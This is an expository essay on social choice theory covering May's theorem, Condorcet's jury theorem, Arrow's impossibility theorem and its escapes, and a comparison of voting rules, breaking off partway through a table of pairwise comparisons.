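# Preference Aggregation, Parliamentary Procedure and Social Choice Theory

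## Individual preferences, collective decisions and majority rule

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn the preferences, votes or judgments of its members into one decision. Electorates, legislatures, courts and expert panels face this problem, and so do engineers who train an AI system on the ratings of many people. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the subject in eighteenth-century France. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered some of their ideas in the nineteenth century, and Duncan Black, Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen made the subject a mathematical discipline in the twentieth. Social choice theorists state the properties they want a voting rule to have and then prove which rules, if any, have them.

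Parliamentary procedure is a practical answer to the same problem. It consists of the rules by which an assembly drafts, amends, debates and votes on proposals in a set order. Every such procedure includes a step that turns the members' votes into a decision. This step is preference aggregation, and it usually follows majority rule.

### The basic terms

A preference ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst. A person who likes x best, then y, then z has the ranking xyz. Theorists usually assume that a ranking is complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. In an example from List (2017), *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, somebody who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a coconut, but a coconut to an apple, has made some kind of mistake. Transitivity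 requires only that preferences be consistent. They may be selfish or public-spirited, and List points out that the study of aggregation does not assume self-interested voters.

A profile lists the preferences (or votes) of every member of a group. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective decision to each profile, so it can be written as a table with a row for each possible profile and the decision at the end of the row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a formula for the number of possible rules. Three voters choosing between two options, x and y, with no abstentions, can produce 2³ = 8 profiles. Each profile can lead to x, y or a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. These include a rule under which the first member decides everything and one under which the option with fewer votes wins. Anyone who defends majority rule has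 to explain why the group should prefer it to the alternatives.

People do not always vote for the option they prefer. Sincere voting means choosing the option one prefers at each vote, without considering later votes or other voters. Strategic voting means voting against one's true preference to get a better final outcome. For example, a voter whose favorite candidate has no chance may vote for whichever of the two front-runners they dislike less. With two options and majority rule, a voter who only wants their preferred option to win has no reason to vote strategically, because a vote for the other option can never help the preferred one.

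### May's theorem

Under majority rule between two options, x and y, each vote for x counts as +1, each vote for y as −1 and each abstention as 0. The group chooses x if the sum is positive and y if it is negative, and there is a tie if it is zero.

Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only aggregation rule for two options that meets four conditions. One of them, universal domain, requires the rule to yield a result, possibly a tie, for every possible profile of individual preferences. A group wants this because it cannot know beforehand how its members will divide, and a rule that omits some profiles may leave it without a result.

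Anonymity means that a voting rule treats all voters equally, so the decision stays the same if two members exchange ballots. Dictatorship violates anonymity, and so does any rule that gives the chair two votes.

A voting rule is neutral if it treats the options equally, so that if every voter switched sides, the decision would switch too. A two-thirds requirement for changing a constitution violates neutrality, because the existing text can survive with the support of little more than a third of voters.

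Positive responsiveness requires that if option x is winning or tied and one voter shifts towards x, then x wins outright. Without this condition, extra support could hurt an option, as it would under a rule that the option with fewer votes wins. Extra support could also make no difference, as would often happen if the group stayed undecided until everyone agreed.

*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009), a set of slides on May's paper, gives the proof in three steps. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose that in a committee of five, two vote for x, two vote for y and one abstains, and that x wins. If the four who voted all switch sides, y must win by neutrality. But the count is still two, two and one abstention, so by anonymity x must still win. This contradiction shows that equal numbers must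 produce a tie. If the abstainer then votes for x, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and x wins by three to two. Further votes for x cannot undo the win, so x wins whenever it has more votes than y. By neutrality the same holds for y, and this is majority rule.

So anyone who rejects majority rule for a two-way choice must reject at least one of the four conditions, and people sometimes do so with good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence as a justified breach of neutrality, since a court that convicts only on a large majority deliberately favours acquittal. Parliaments also breach neutrality slightly when their rules provide that a motion fails on a tie, since the status quo then wins with exactly half the votes. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, notes that some consider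 positive responsiveness too strong. Few people would object to its requirement that gaining a vote never make an option lose. But it also requires that a single changed vote settle any tie, even in an electorate of fifty million, and it is not illogical for a group to prefer to remain undecided until one side has a clear margin.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

May's conditions concern the fairness of the procedure, but a fair procedure can still produce a foolish decision. Condorcet's argument, in his 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*, concerns whether the majority reaches the correct answer. It applies only to questions whose correct answer does not depend on the vote, such as whether a defendant committed the crime or whether a bridge will hold.

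Condorcet assumed that voters are competent and independent. Competence means that each voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. Independence means that, given the facts, whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd-numbered group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single member, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

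If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, the probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The probability that only the first two are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong, the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.144 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, almost five percentage points higher than for each voter alone. This probability rises to about 0.683 with five voters and about 0.98 with 101.

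If voters judge independently and each is right with probability p, then by the law of large numbers the share of correct votes in a large group will be close to p. When p is 0.6, about 60 per cent of a large electorate will be right, so the majority is very likely to be right. When p is 0.4, the majority in a group of three is right with probability 0.352, and this probability falls towards zero as voters are added.

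No theorem can settle whether voters do better than a coin toss, because that depends on the question they face. The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) observes that actual jurors confer and presumably influence one another, and that American criminal juries require unanimity. A secret ballot without discussion would not make votes independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other still see the same witnesses, read the same reports, and share a language and habits of thought. Shared evidence that misleads one voter tends to mislead the rest.

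Suppose that in three cases out of four the evidence is sound and each juror is right with probability 0.7, while in the fourth a witness lies convincingly and each juror is right with probability 0.3. Averaged over all cases, a juror is right 60 per cent of the time. A jury of a million will be right almost always in the sound cases and almost never in the others, so its overall reliability is about 75 per cent. Adding jurors cannot raise it above that level, because they all hear the same false testimony.

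Applying the theorem separately to the sound and the misleading cases makes the jurors' errors independent again within each kind of case, but it violates the competence assumption, because jurors do worse than chance in the misleading cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems treats this as a fundamental tension: the more of the shared circumstances one holds fixed to secure independence, the less plausible it becomes that voters are competent in every one of those circumstances. It seems right to conclude, as the entry does, that the promise of near-infallible crowds is untenable, but that the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable survives on weaker assumptions.

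The simple theorem assumes that all voters are equally reliable. When reliabilities differ and the group knows them, giving each voter one vote is no longer best. List's *Social Choice Theory*, an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, gives the best weights as proportional to log(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. If one member of a panel is right with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6 each, the expert's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the panel should follow the expert. A majority vote would lower the panel's reliability from 0.9 to 0.792.

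Jurors who all want the correct verdict may still have a reason to vote against their own judgment. A juror's vote changes a majority verdict only when the others split evenly. An even split is evidence about the case, and a juror who takes it into account may decide that the opposite vote is more likely to produce the correct verdict. Strategic voting can therefore occur even with two options and no conflict of interest, when voters have different information.

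### The Rae-Taylor argument

Many collective decisions have no right answer of the kind that Condorcet assumed. If a village must choose between a swimming pool and a library, the residents may want different things. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed judging voting rules in such cases by how often a voter gets what he or she wants. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority rule does best by this measure.

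In this model, a voter receives a utility of 1 when the decision matches his or her preference and 0 when it does not. Each voter is equally likely, in advance, to favour either side of any question. With three voters who decide independently, a voter loses under majority rule only when both of the others disagree, which happens a quarter of the time, so the voter's expected utility is 3/4. If any change to the status quo instead requires unanimous consent, expected utility is 5/8. Half the time the voter prefers the status quo and is sure to keep it, which contributes 1/2. The other half of the time the voter wants change and gets it only if both of the others want it too, which adds 1/8.

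A dictator does better than 3/4 by winning every vote. The result therefore concerns rules that count everyone's vote alike, or equivalently, a person choosing a rule without knowing which voter he or she will be. It also assumes even odds. A permanent minority that votes as a bloc against an opposing bloc can lose every vote under majority rule, however well its members would do on average over hypothetical questions.

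The most consequential assumption in using utilities of only 1 and 0 is that everyone who wins gains the same amount. Suppose a new road would be worth 1 unit to each of two residents, but a third would lose a house worth 5 units. The majority would approve the road, at a net loss of 3 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ, majority rule maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. Azrieli (2015) describes the result as a conflict between the utilitarian's aim and the principle of one person, one vote.

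To weight votes by stakes, a group would have to measure the stakes, and the people best placed to report them have every reason to exaggerate. Equal votes are a crude approximation, but nobody can manipulate them by exaggerating. They work tolerably well when no group of voters regularly has more to lose than the rest.

### Three options

All three defences concern a choice between two options. With a third option, May's conditions no longer single out one rule. Arrow, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, pointed out that plurality voting (the option with the most first places wins) and rank-order summation (each option earns points for its place in every ranking) both satisfy them. Rae's test no longer favours a single rule either. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) asked which rule serves an individual voter best when there are three or more options and everyone has equal weight. Plurality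 voting is best for a voter who wants the greatest chance of getting his or her first choice, and rank-order summation is best for one who wants the best average rank for the outcome.

A natural way to extend majority rule to more than two options is to hold a majority vote on every pair. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters have the rankings xyz, yxz and zyx. Then y beats both x and z by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though each option has one first place. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, give a formal reason for choosing such an option. They adapt May's conditions of anonymity, neutrality and responsiveness to larger sets and add a fourth, that removing a losing option should not change the winner. For profiles that have a Condorcet winner and no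 voters who are indifferent between options, the only rule that meets all four conditions is the one that selects the Condorcet winner.

Not every profile has one. If the second and third voters in the example each swap their two lower choices, the rankings become xyz, yzx and zxy, and every voter keeps the same favourite. The pairwise votes are then as follows.

| Vote | Voter 1 (xyz) | Voter 2 (yzx) | Voter 3 (zxy) | Result |
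|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | x | x wins 2–1 |
| y against z | y | y | z | y wins 2–1 |
| z against x | x | z | z | z wins 2–1 |

A majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet also discovered. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, he found it when he tried to extend his method for juries to three or more alternatives. The cycle arises even though each voter's ranking is transitive, because each majority consists of different people. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. The same cycle can occur in a large electorate. If a third of a nation's voters held each ranking, each majority would be two thirds of the electorate.

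May had suggested that a group's choice from a larger set could be built up from its choices between pairs, so that the case of two options would be enough. Arrow replied that this works only if the group's pairwise choices are transitive, and here they are not. (Arrow's 1951 theorem extends the difficulty far beyond majority voting.) No rule can pick a single winner from these three ballots without favouring one of the voters or one of the options. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x turns the three rankings into one another, so the profile still contains the same ballots, but cast by different voters. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must therefore declare a three-way tie.

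## Arrow's theorem and what each way out costs

Condorcet, Borda and Dodgson studied how particular voting rules behave. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that any acceptable rule should have and asked which rules have all of them. He proved that none do when there are three or more options. A group can therefore avoid majority cycles only by giving up one of the other properties.

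### The five conditions

Arrow's problem starts with a fixed set of options and a finite group of people. Their rankings may include ties. They contain only the order in which people place the options, and nothing about how strongly they feel. In the form that later writers settled on, the conditions are these:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
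- Collective rationality: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the group also ranks x against y the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preference between any two options is always the group's preference too, whatever the profile.

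Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options, no aggregation rule satisfies all five.

Independence is the least familiar of these. Suppose a village ranks a swimming pool above a library, with a park as the third option. Some residents then change their minds about the park, but none change how they rank the pool against the library. Independence requires that the village still rank the pool above the library.

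Pairwise majority voting meets four of the five conditions but fails collective rationality because it can produce cycles. With only two options, it meets all five. Universal domain is demanding even in small cases. One person can rank three options in 13 ways if ties count, so a rule for three people must give a result for 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

### From decisive groups to a dictator

Cato notes that most proofs of the theorem rest on two lemmas about decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking places x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. It is almost decisive for x over y if the collective ranking places x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. By the Pareto principle, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof starts from this fact and shrinks the decisive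 group until only one person remains.

The first lemma is that a group that is almost decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair. Suppose a group G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be a third option. Universal domain allows any profile, so take one in which every member of G ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z and may order those two either way.

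The collective ranking places x above y because G is almost decisive for that pair. It places y above z because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, it places x above z. The people outside G could have held any view about x and z, and by independence only views about x and z can affect the collective ranking of that pair. So G is decisive for x over z.

A similar profile lets z replace x instead. Suppose the members of G rank the options zxy, and everyone else prefers both z and y to x. The Pareto principle places z above x, and G's power places x above y, so z comes above y whatever the others think about z and y. Repeated replacements extend G's power to every pair. For example, it extends from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x. *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (Starr and Moon, 2010) works through the cases with four or more options.

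According to the second lemma, any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split such a group into two parts, G1 and G2, and consider this profile:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x | y | z |
| G2 | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

These are the rankings from Condorcet's cycle. Everyone in G1 and G2 prefers y to z, and together they are decisive, so y comes above z in the social ranking. If x also comes above z, then G1 has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers z to x. G1 is then almost decisive for x over z, and by the first lemma it is decisive for every pair.

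If x is not above z, then z is at least as high as x. Since y is above z, y must be above x. Only G2 prefers y to x, so G2 is decisive for every pair.

In either case, a smaller group has all the power of the larger one. In a finite electorate, splitting the decisive group repeatedly must end with a single person who is decisive for every pair. That person is a dictator, so any rule that meets the other four conditions violates non-dictatorship.

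The dictatorship is a property of the rule, not the result of anyone seizing power. Universal domain supplies the profiles used in the argument, the Pareto principle and transitivity determine how the group ranks the options in them, and independence extends each result to every other profile. The argument fails if any one of these conditions is dropped.

### Universal domain

The case for universal domain is the same as in May's theorem, because a group chooses its rule before it knows how its members will divide. Arrow accepted that this argument weakens when the group knows something about its members' preferences in advance. If selfish people are sharing a pie, their rule need not handle profiles in which someone wants a smaller slice.

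But excluding some profiles helps only if it excludes the troublesome ones. Selfishness does not. Suppose three selfish people divide 100 coins by majority vote:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer B to A, persons 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and persons 1 and 2 prefer A to C.

Other restrictions do prevent cycles. If two of three voters always share the same ranking, that ranking is the majority's. Single-peaked preferences also prevent cycles when the number of voters is odd. Preferences over tax rates, for example, are single-peaked if each person likes a rate less the further it lies from their favourite. Pairwise majority voting on such a domain meets Arrow's other conditions, provided the domain is varied enough that nobody is always on the winning side.

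The drawback is that the guarantee holds only while preferences stay within the domain, and a constitution cannot keep them there. Preferences that are predictable on most questions are not enough, because if members of a legislature may rank some three options in any way, the theorem applies to those three.

### Collective rationality

Arrow at first required a collective ranking because he thought social choice should be as rational as individual choice. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group is not a person, so Arrow had no reason to expect it to be as consistent as one. Arrow gave a better argument in the 1963 second edition of his book. If the collective ranking is transitive, the group's final choice does not depend on the path taken to reach it.

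In a majority cycle, where majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, the order of votes determines the winner even though the members and their preferences stay the same. A committee that votes on x against y and then puts the winner against z ends with z. If it starts with y against z and then puts the winner against x, it ends with x.

Charles Plott showed in 1973 that path independence requires less than a full ranking. The group's strict preferences must be transitive, but its ties need not be. This weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other four conditions. For example, a rule satisfies all of them if it places one option above another only when everyone prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. If there are two voters, one with the ranking xyz and the other with zxy, the group prefers x to y, and z ties with both. These preferences contain no cycle, but they are not a full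 ranking because the ties are not transitive.

Under this rule, a reform that 499 members of an assembly want and one opposes only ties with the status quo. Allan Gibbard proved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, that every rule of this kind creates a set of oligarchs, who can decide any question when they agree and who each have a veto when they do not. Gibbard called such rules "liberum veto" oligarchies, a term that recalls the right of a single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. The group seldom decides anything if everyone is an oligarch, but having only a few oligarchs leaves everyone else with no say against them.

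A group could instead keep pairwise majority voting and accept the cycles. It would then need a further procedure to reach a decision when a cycle occurs, and that procedure would help determine the outcome.

### The Pareto principle

Arrow thought that nobody would dispute the Pareto principle except someone who wished to deny people whatever they want. The rules that drop it give little reason to disagree. One rule imposes the same ranking on every profile, as a sacred text might, and satisfies the other four conditions because it ignores everyone. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes another, in which a society considers one member's opinions so strange that it always adopts the opposite of that member's preference. Even when everyone, including this member, prefers c to d, the society must rank d above c.

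A more serious objection to the principle itself is that people can agree on a choice for reasons that contradict each other. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. They cannot both be right, so their unanimity is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. The objection has much less force when everyone knows what each option will bring.

Amartya Sen's 1970 objection does not depend on uncertainty. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it.

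Suppose each man's preference settles whether he reads the book or nobody does. Society must then rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule with universal domain can avoid all such cycles while respecting both the Pareto principle and even this minimal form of individual rights. His proof does not use independence, so giving up that condition would not help.

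Some critics reply that society should disregard meddlesome preferences about what other people read. Others reject Sen's account of rights. They hold that a right to read a book is a right to act in a certain way, and does not require society to rank outcomes as the reader does.

Sen's example gives a good reason to let rights override unanimity in some cases, but it does not provide an escape from Arrow's theorem. A society could suspend the Pareto principle for duels and private reading and still face the theorem when ranking three budgets.

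### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Arrow illustrated independence with an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The example does not quite fit, because the death removes an option and leaves voters' preferences unchanged, whereas independence compares two profiles with the same options but some different preferences.

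Arrow added in 1963 that a group can observe preferences only among the options open to it, so it should rely only on those preferences. Gerry Mackie replies with the example of the 2000 American presidential election. Nobody would consult voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln to decide between George W. Bush and Al Gore, and independence rightly excludes them. But it also excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, even though those opinions were as observable as any others and, in the ordinary sense, relevant.

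The Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except independence. With four candidates, each voter's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD. A's score is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and B's is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B wins. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, giving ACDB, B's score falls to 9 and A wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

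Whether this is a fault depends on why the first voter moved B. A voter who has come to think B worse than C and D probably sees a wider gap between A and B than before, and a group might reasonably take that into account. A voter who still thinks B second best, and only wants A to win, casts the same ballot but has gained by misreporting. Iain McLean defends independence because, he argues, rules without it are grossly open to manipulation.

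There is also an argument from fairness against independence. In an example by Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Someone proposes taking an apple and an orange from Bob and giving them to Ann. Ann is bound to favour this and Bob to oppose it. A natural way to judge between them is to ask whether either would prefer the other's basket, before or after the transfer. Depending on their tastes, the present division may be free of envy and the new one not, or the reverse. But this test uses their rankings of a third option, swapping baskets. Since their preferences about the transfer itself are the same in every case, independence requires the same answer whatever their tastes.

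Elections give up independence more often than any other condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all familiar voting methods that ask people to rank three or more options violate it. Giving it up seems reasonable, because a group that uses the Borda count still always gets a ranking, respects unanimity and counts everyone's ballot alike. The drawback is that opinions about a third option can change how the group ranks two others.

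### Non-dictatorship

Adopting one person's ranking as the group's violates non-dictatorship but meets the other four conditions. The objection is obvious, though the condition's name is slightly misleading, because Arrow's dictator is someone with whom the group always agrees, and that person need not have any power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and takes on those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that uses pairwise majority voting, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority. The group therefore shares every strict preference Zelig has, so he is a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only copies his neighbour. The example works because Zelig's copying restricts the possible profiles. With universal domain, a dictator also prevails in profiles where everyone else disagrees with him, and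 it is hard to see how a follower could do that.

### Ratings and comparisons of welfare

All these escapes keep Arrow's assumption that people submit only rankings. A 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that Arrow overlooked the possibility of people grading the options. Suppose the three voters in the majority cycle, with rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, each grade their favourite excellent and their last choice poor. The first two grade their middle options fair, but the third grades x good. If the group ranks options by median grade, x wins with a median of good, while y and z have medians of fair.

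No cycle can arise, because each option has one median grade. The comparison of x with y also depends only on the grades that voters gave to x and y. This works only if "good" means much the same to every voter and voters do not regrade x when another option is added to the ballot.

Numerical ratings carry more information than grades, but Sen showed in 1970 that this is not enough. If nobody can say how one person's numbers relate to another's, Arrow's impossibility returns. Two policies and three people are enough to illustrate the difficulty:

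| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy x | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Policy y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |

Utilitarians add up welfare and prefer x. The maximin rule, a version of John Rawls's difference principle, ranks policies by the welfare of the worst-off person and favours y. Suppose person 3's scale is arbitrary, so that multiplying that person's two numbers by ten makes no real difference. The totals become 27 for x and 50 for y, and the lowest values become 8 for x and 5 for y, so both verdicts reverse. Neither rule makes sense unless welfare is comparable between people.

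The two rules require different comparisons between people. Adding 10 to person 3's welfare under both policies leaves x ahead on total welfare, by 28 to 24, but reverses the maximin ranking. Utilitarians therefore need to compare only the size of people's gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing how well off people are. Replacing all six numbers with their natural logarithms leaves the maximin ranking unchanged, because the same people remain worst off, but reverses the utilitarian ranking, with x now behind by about 4.28 to 4.61.

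Sen's framework turns such examples into a general method. It specifies which changes of scale leave the information about welfare unchanged, and requires that those changes leave the collective ranking unchanged too. Under any assumption that allows comparisons of gains or of levels, some rule satisfies the counterparts of all five of Arrow's conditions. Even a zero point shared by everyone is enough. For example, a government that can tell who lies below a poverty line, and nothing else about welfare, can rank policies by how many people they leave below it and use one person's preference to break ties.

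The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award observes that nothing worthwhile can be said about inequality without comparing different people's welfare. But Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, which is plausible if welfare is a feeling that only the person who has it can experience. One way to get a common scale is to set each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. This treats satisfaction as a measure of how well people's lives go, though, even for people with expensive tastes and people who have learned to want little.

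The scale also depends on which options are available. If someone rates x at 10, y at 6 and z at 0, the rescaled gap between x and y is 0.4. If z is withdrawn, y becomes the worst option and the gap grows to 1, so a third option still affects the comparison. Governments can avoid these difficulties by measuring income, health or other resources instead. They must then decide which resources matter, and people's own rankings no longer determine the result.

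Some plausible rules remain unavailable even with comparability. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the feasible rules are insensitive to a range of distributional issues. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that, under this kind of comparability and some further conditions of fairness and consistency, the only rules left are utilitarian ones and a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. A rule that gives extra weight to the badly off without giving them absolute priority requires still more information, including a meaningful zero.

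Richer inputs suit some tasks better than others. An official comparing tax policies may have good evidence about who is poor, but the organiser of an election has only what voters choose to report.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also derived a sum of utilities, but from assumptions about choice under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken the summing for granted.

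He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, follow expected utility theory, in which a gamble's utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed a form of the Pareto principle, that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. It follows that social utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking.

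A two-person case shows where the sum comes from. Suppose one outcome gives the two people utilities of 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives them 5 each. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 5. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and the equal outcome, so society must be too. Society's utility for the coin toss is the average of its utilities for the two unequal outcomes, so its utility for the equal outcome must also be that average. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only weighted sums have this property in general. Society therefore cannot prefer equal utilities as such.

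Harsanyi avoids Arrow's conclusion by using preferences over gambles instead of simple rankings, and by considering a single profile. Independence relates the results for different profiles, so his theorem does not use it. The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten produces the same social ranking. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning without a common unit for Ann's utility and Bob's, so the problem of interpersonal comparison remains.

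Sen questioned whether these utilities measure welfare. A cautious person may prefer £40 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing. If £0 is given a utility of zero, £40 then has more than half the utility of £100 on Harsanyi's scale. This may reflect only the person's dislike of risk, not how much good the money would do.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumptions about society. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a medicine that only one of them can have, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to Ann outright. But a society that obeys expected utility theory and is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob must also be indifferent between either of these and the coin toss. One reply is that the outcomes should include how fairly people were treated, but then the theorem implies less about which outcomes are equally good. Diamond's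 example is a good reason to doubt that expected utility theory applies to societies as it does to individuals, though it does not refute the mathematics.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all five conditions in every possible profile. This does not imply that every rule works badly, or that all rules are equally bad. A rule that violates independence in one profile out of a million fails Arrow's test, as does one that violates it in every profile, but a group would have good reason to prefer the first. Pairwise majority voting produces a transitive ranking whenever there is no cycle, so how much cycles matter depends partly on how often they occur.

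Arrow's conditions are value judgments, as he himself called them, and reasonable people accept exceptions to each one. William Riker read the theorem as refuting the idea that elections express the will of the people, but that conclusion depends on premises about democracy that are not part of the theorem. Sen (2014) takes the opposite view, that Arrow's result and the research it inspired have greatly strengthened our ability to reason about collective decisions. The proof supports Sen on this point, because anyone who proposes a voting rule can now say which condition it breaks and argue that breaking it is justified.

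The theorem also applies outside voting, wherever several rankings have to be combined into one. In 1954 Kenneth May applied it to a single person who compares options by several criteria. If someone compares three flats by rent, size and location, and always prefers the flat that is better on at least two of these criteria, their preferences can form a cycle, just as a committee's can.

But the conditions need a separate defence in each setting. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that universal domain makes little sense when the criteria are moral values. A voting rule has to allow for other rankings because a voter might have ranked the options differently, whereas on her account a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way.

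## Why voting rules disagree and invite strategic voting

Most elections need only a winner, not a complete ranking of the options. Many rules for choosing a winner sound reasonable on their own, but they can pick different winners from the same ballots. Nearly every rule also sometimes gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Six voting rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the main rules:

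- Plurality: each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins.
- Two-round runoff: each voter names one option. If none gets more than half the votes, the two leading options go to a second vote. France elects its president this way.
- Instant runoff, also called ranked-choice voting: voters rank the options. If no option has more than half the first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots passes to the next remaining option on that ballot. This continues until one option has a majority.
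- The Borda count: voters rank the options, which earn points for their places. With five options, the scale here runs from 4 for first place to 0 for last, but ending it at 1 would give the same winner.
- Approval voting: each voter approves as many options as he or she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins.
- Condorcet methods: voters rank the options, and the Condorcet winner wins if there is one. These methods differ in how they handle cycles. Black's procedure, for example, falls back on the Borda count.

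FairVote, which campaigns for instant runoff, notes in *Comparing single-winner voting methods* that only plurality and the two kinds of runoff have a long record in competitive public elections.

### Five winners from the same ballots

Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, asked students to pick a winner from 55 ballots on five options. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* takes a 55-voter election through five methods and gets five different winners. The following ballots have that property:

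| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 18 votes, against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. The other 37 voters all rank A last, so A would lose to any rival head-to-head.

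In a two-round runoff, A and B reach the second round. All 37 voters who did not choose A in the first round prefer B to A, so B wins by 37 to 18.

Instant runoff takes four rounds and elects C:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

E drops out first, and its six ballots pass to B and C. D drops out next, and its nine ballots go to C, which overtakes both B and A. When B drops out, all 16 of its ballots also go to C.

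The Borda count and the Condorcet methods both depend on the pairwise comparisons. Each row below gives the number of voters who prefer that option to each of the others:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Over E | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
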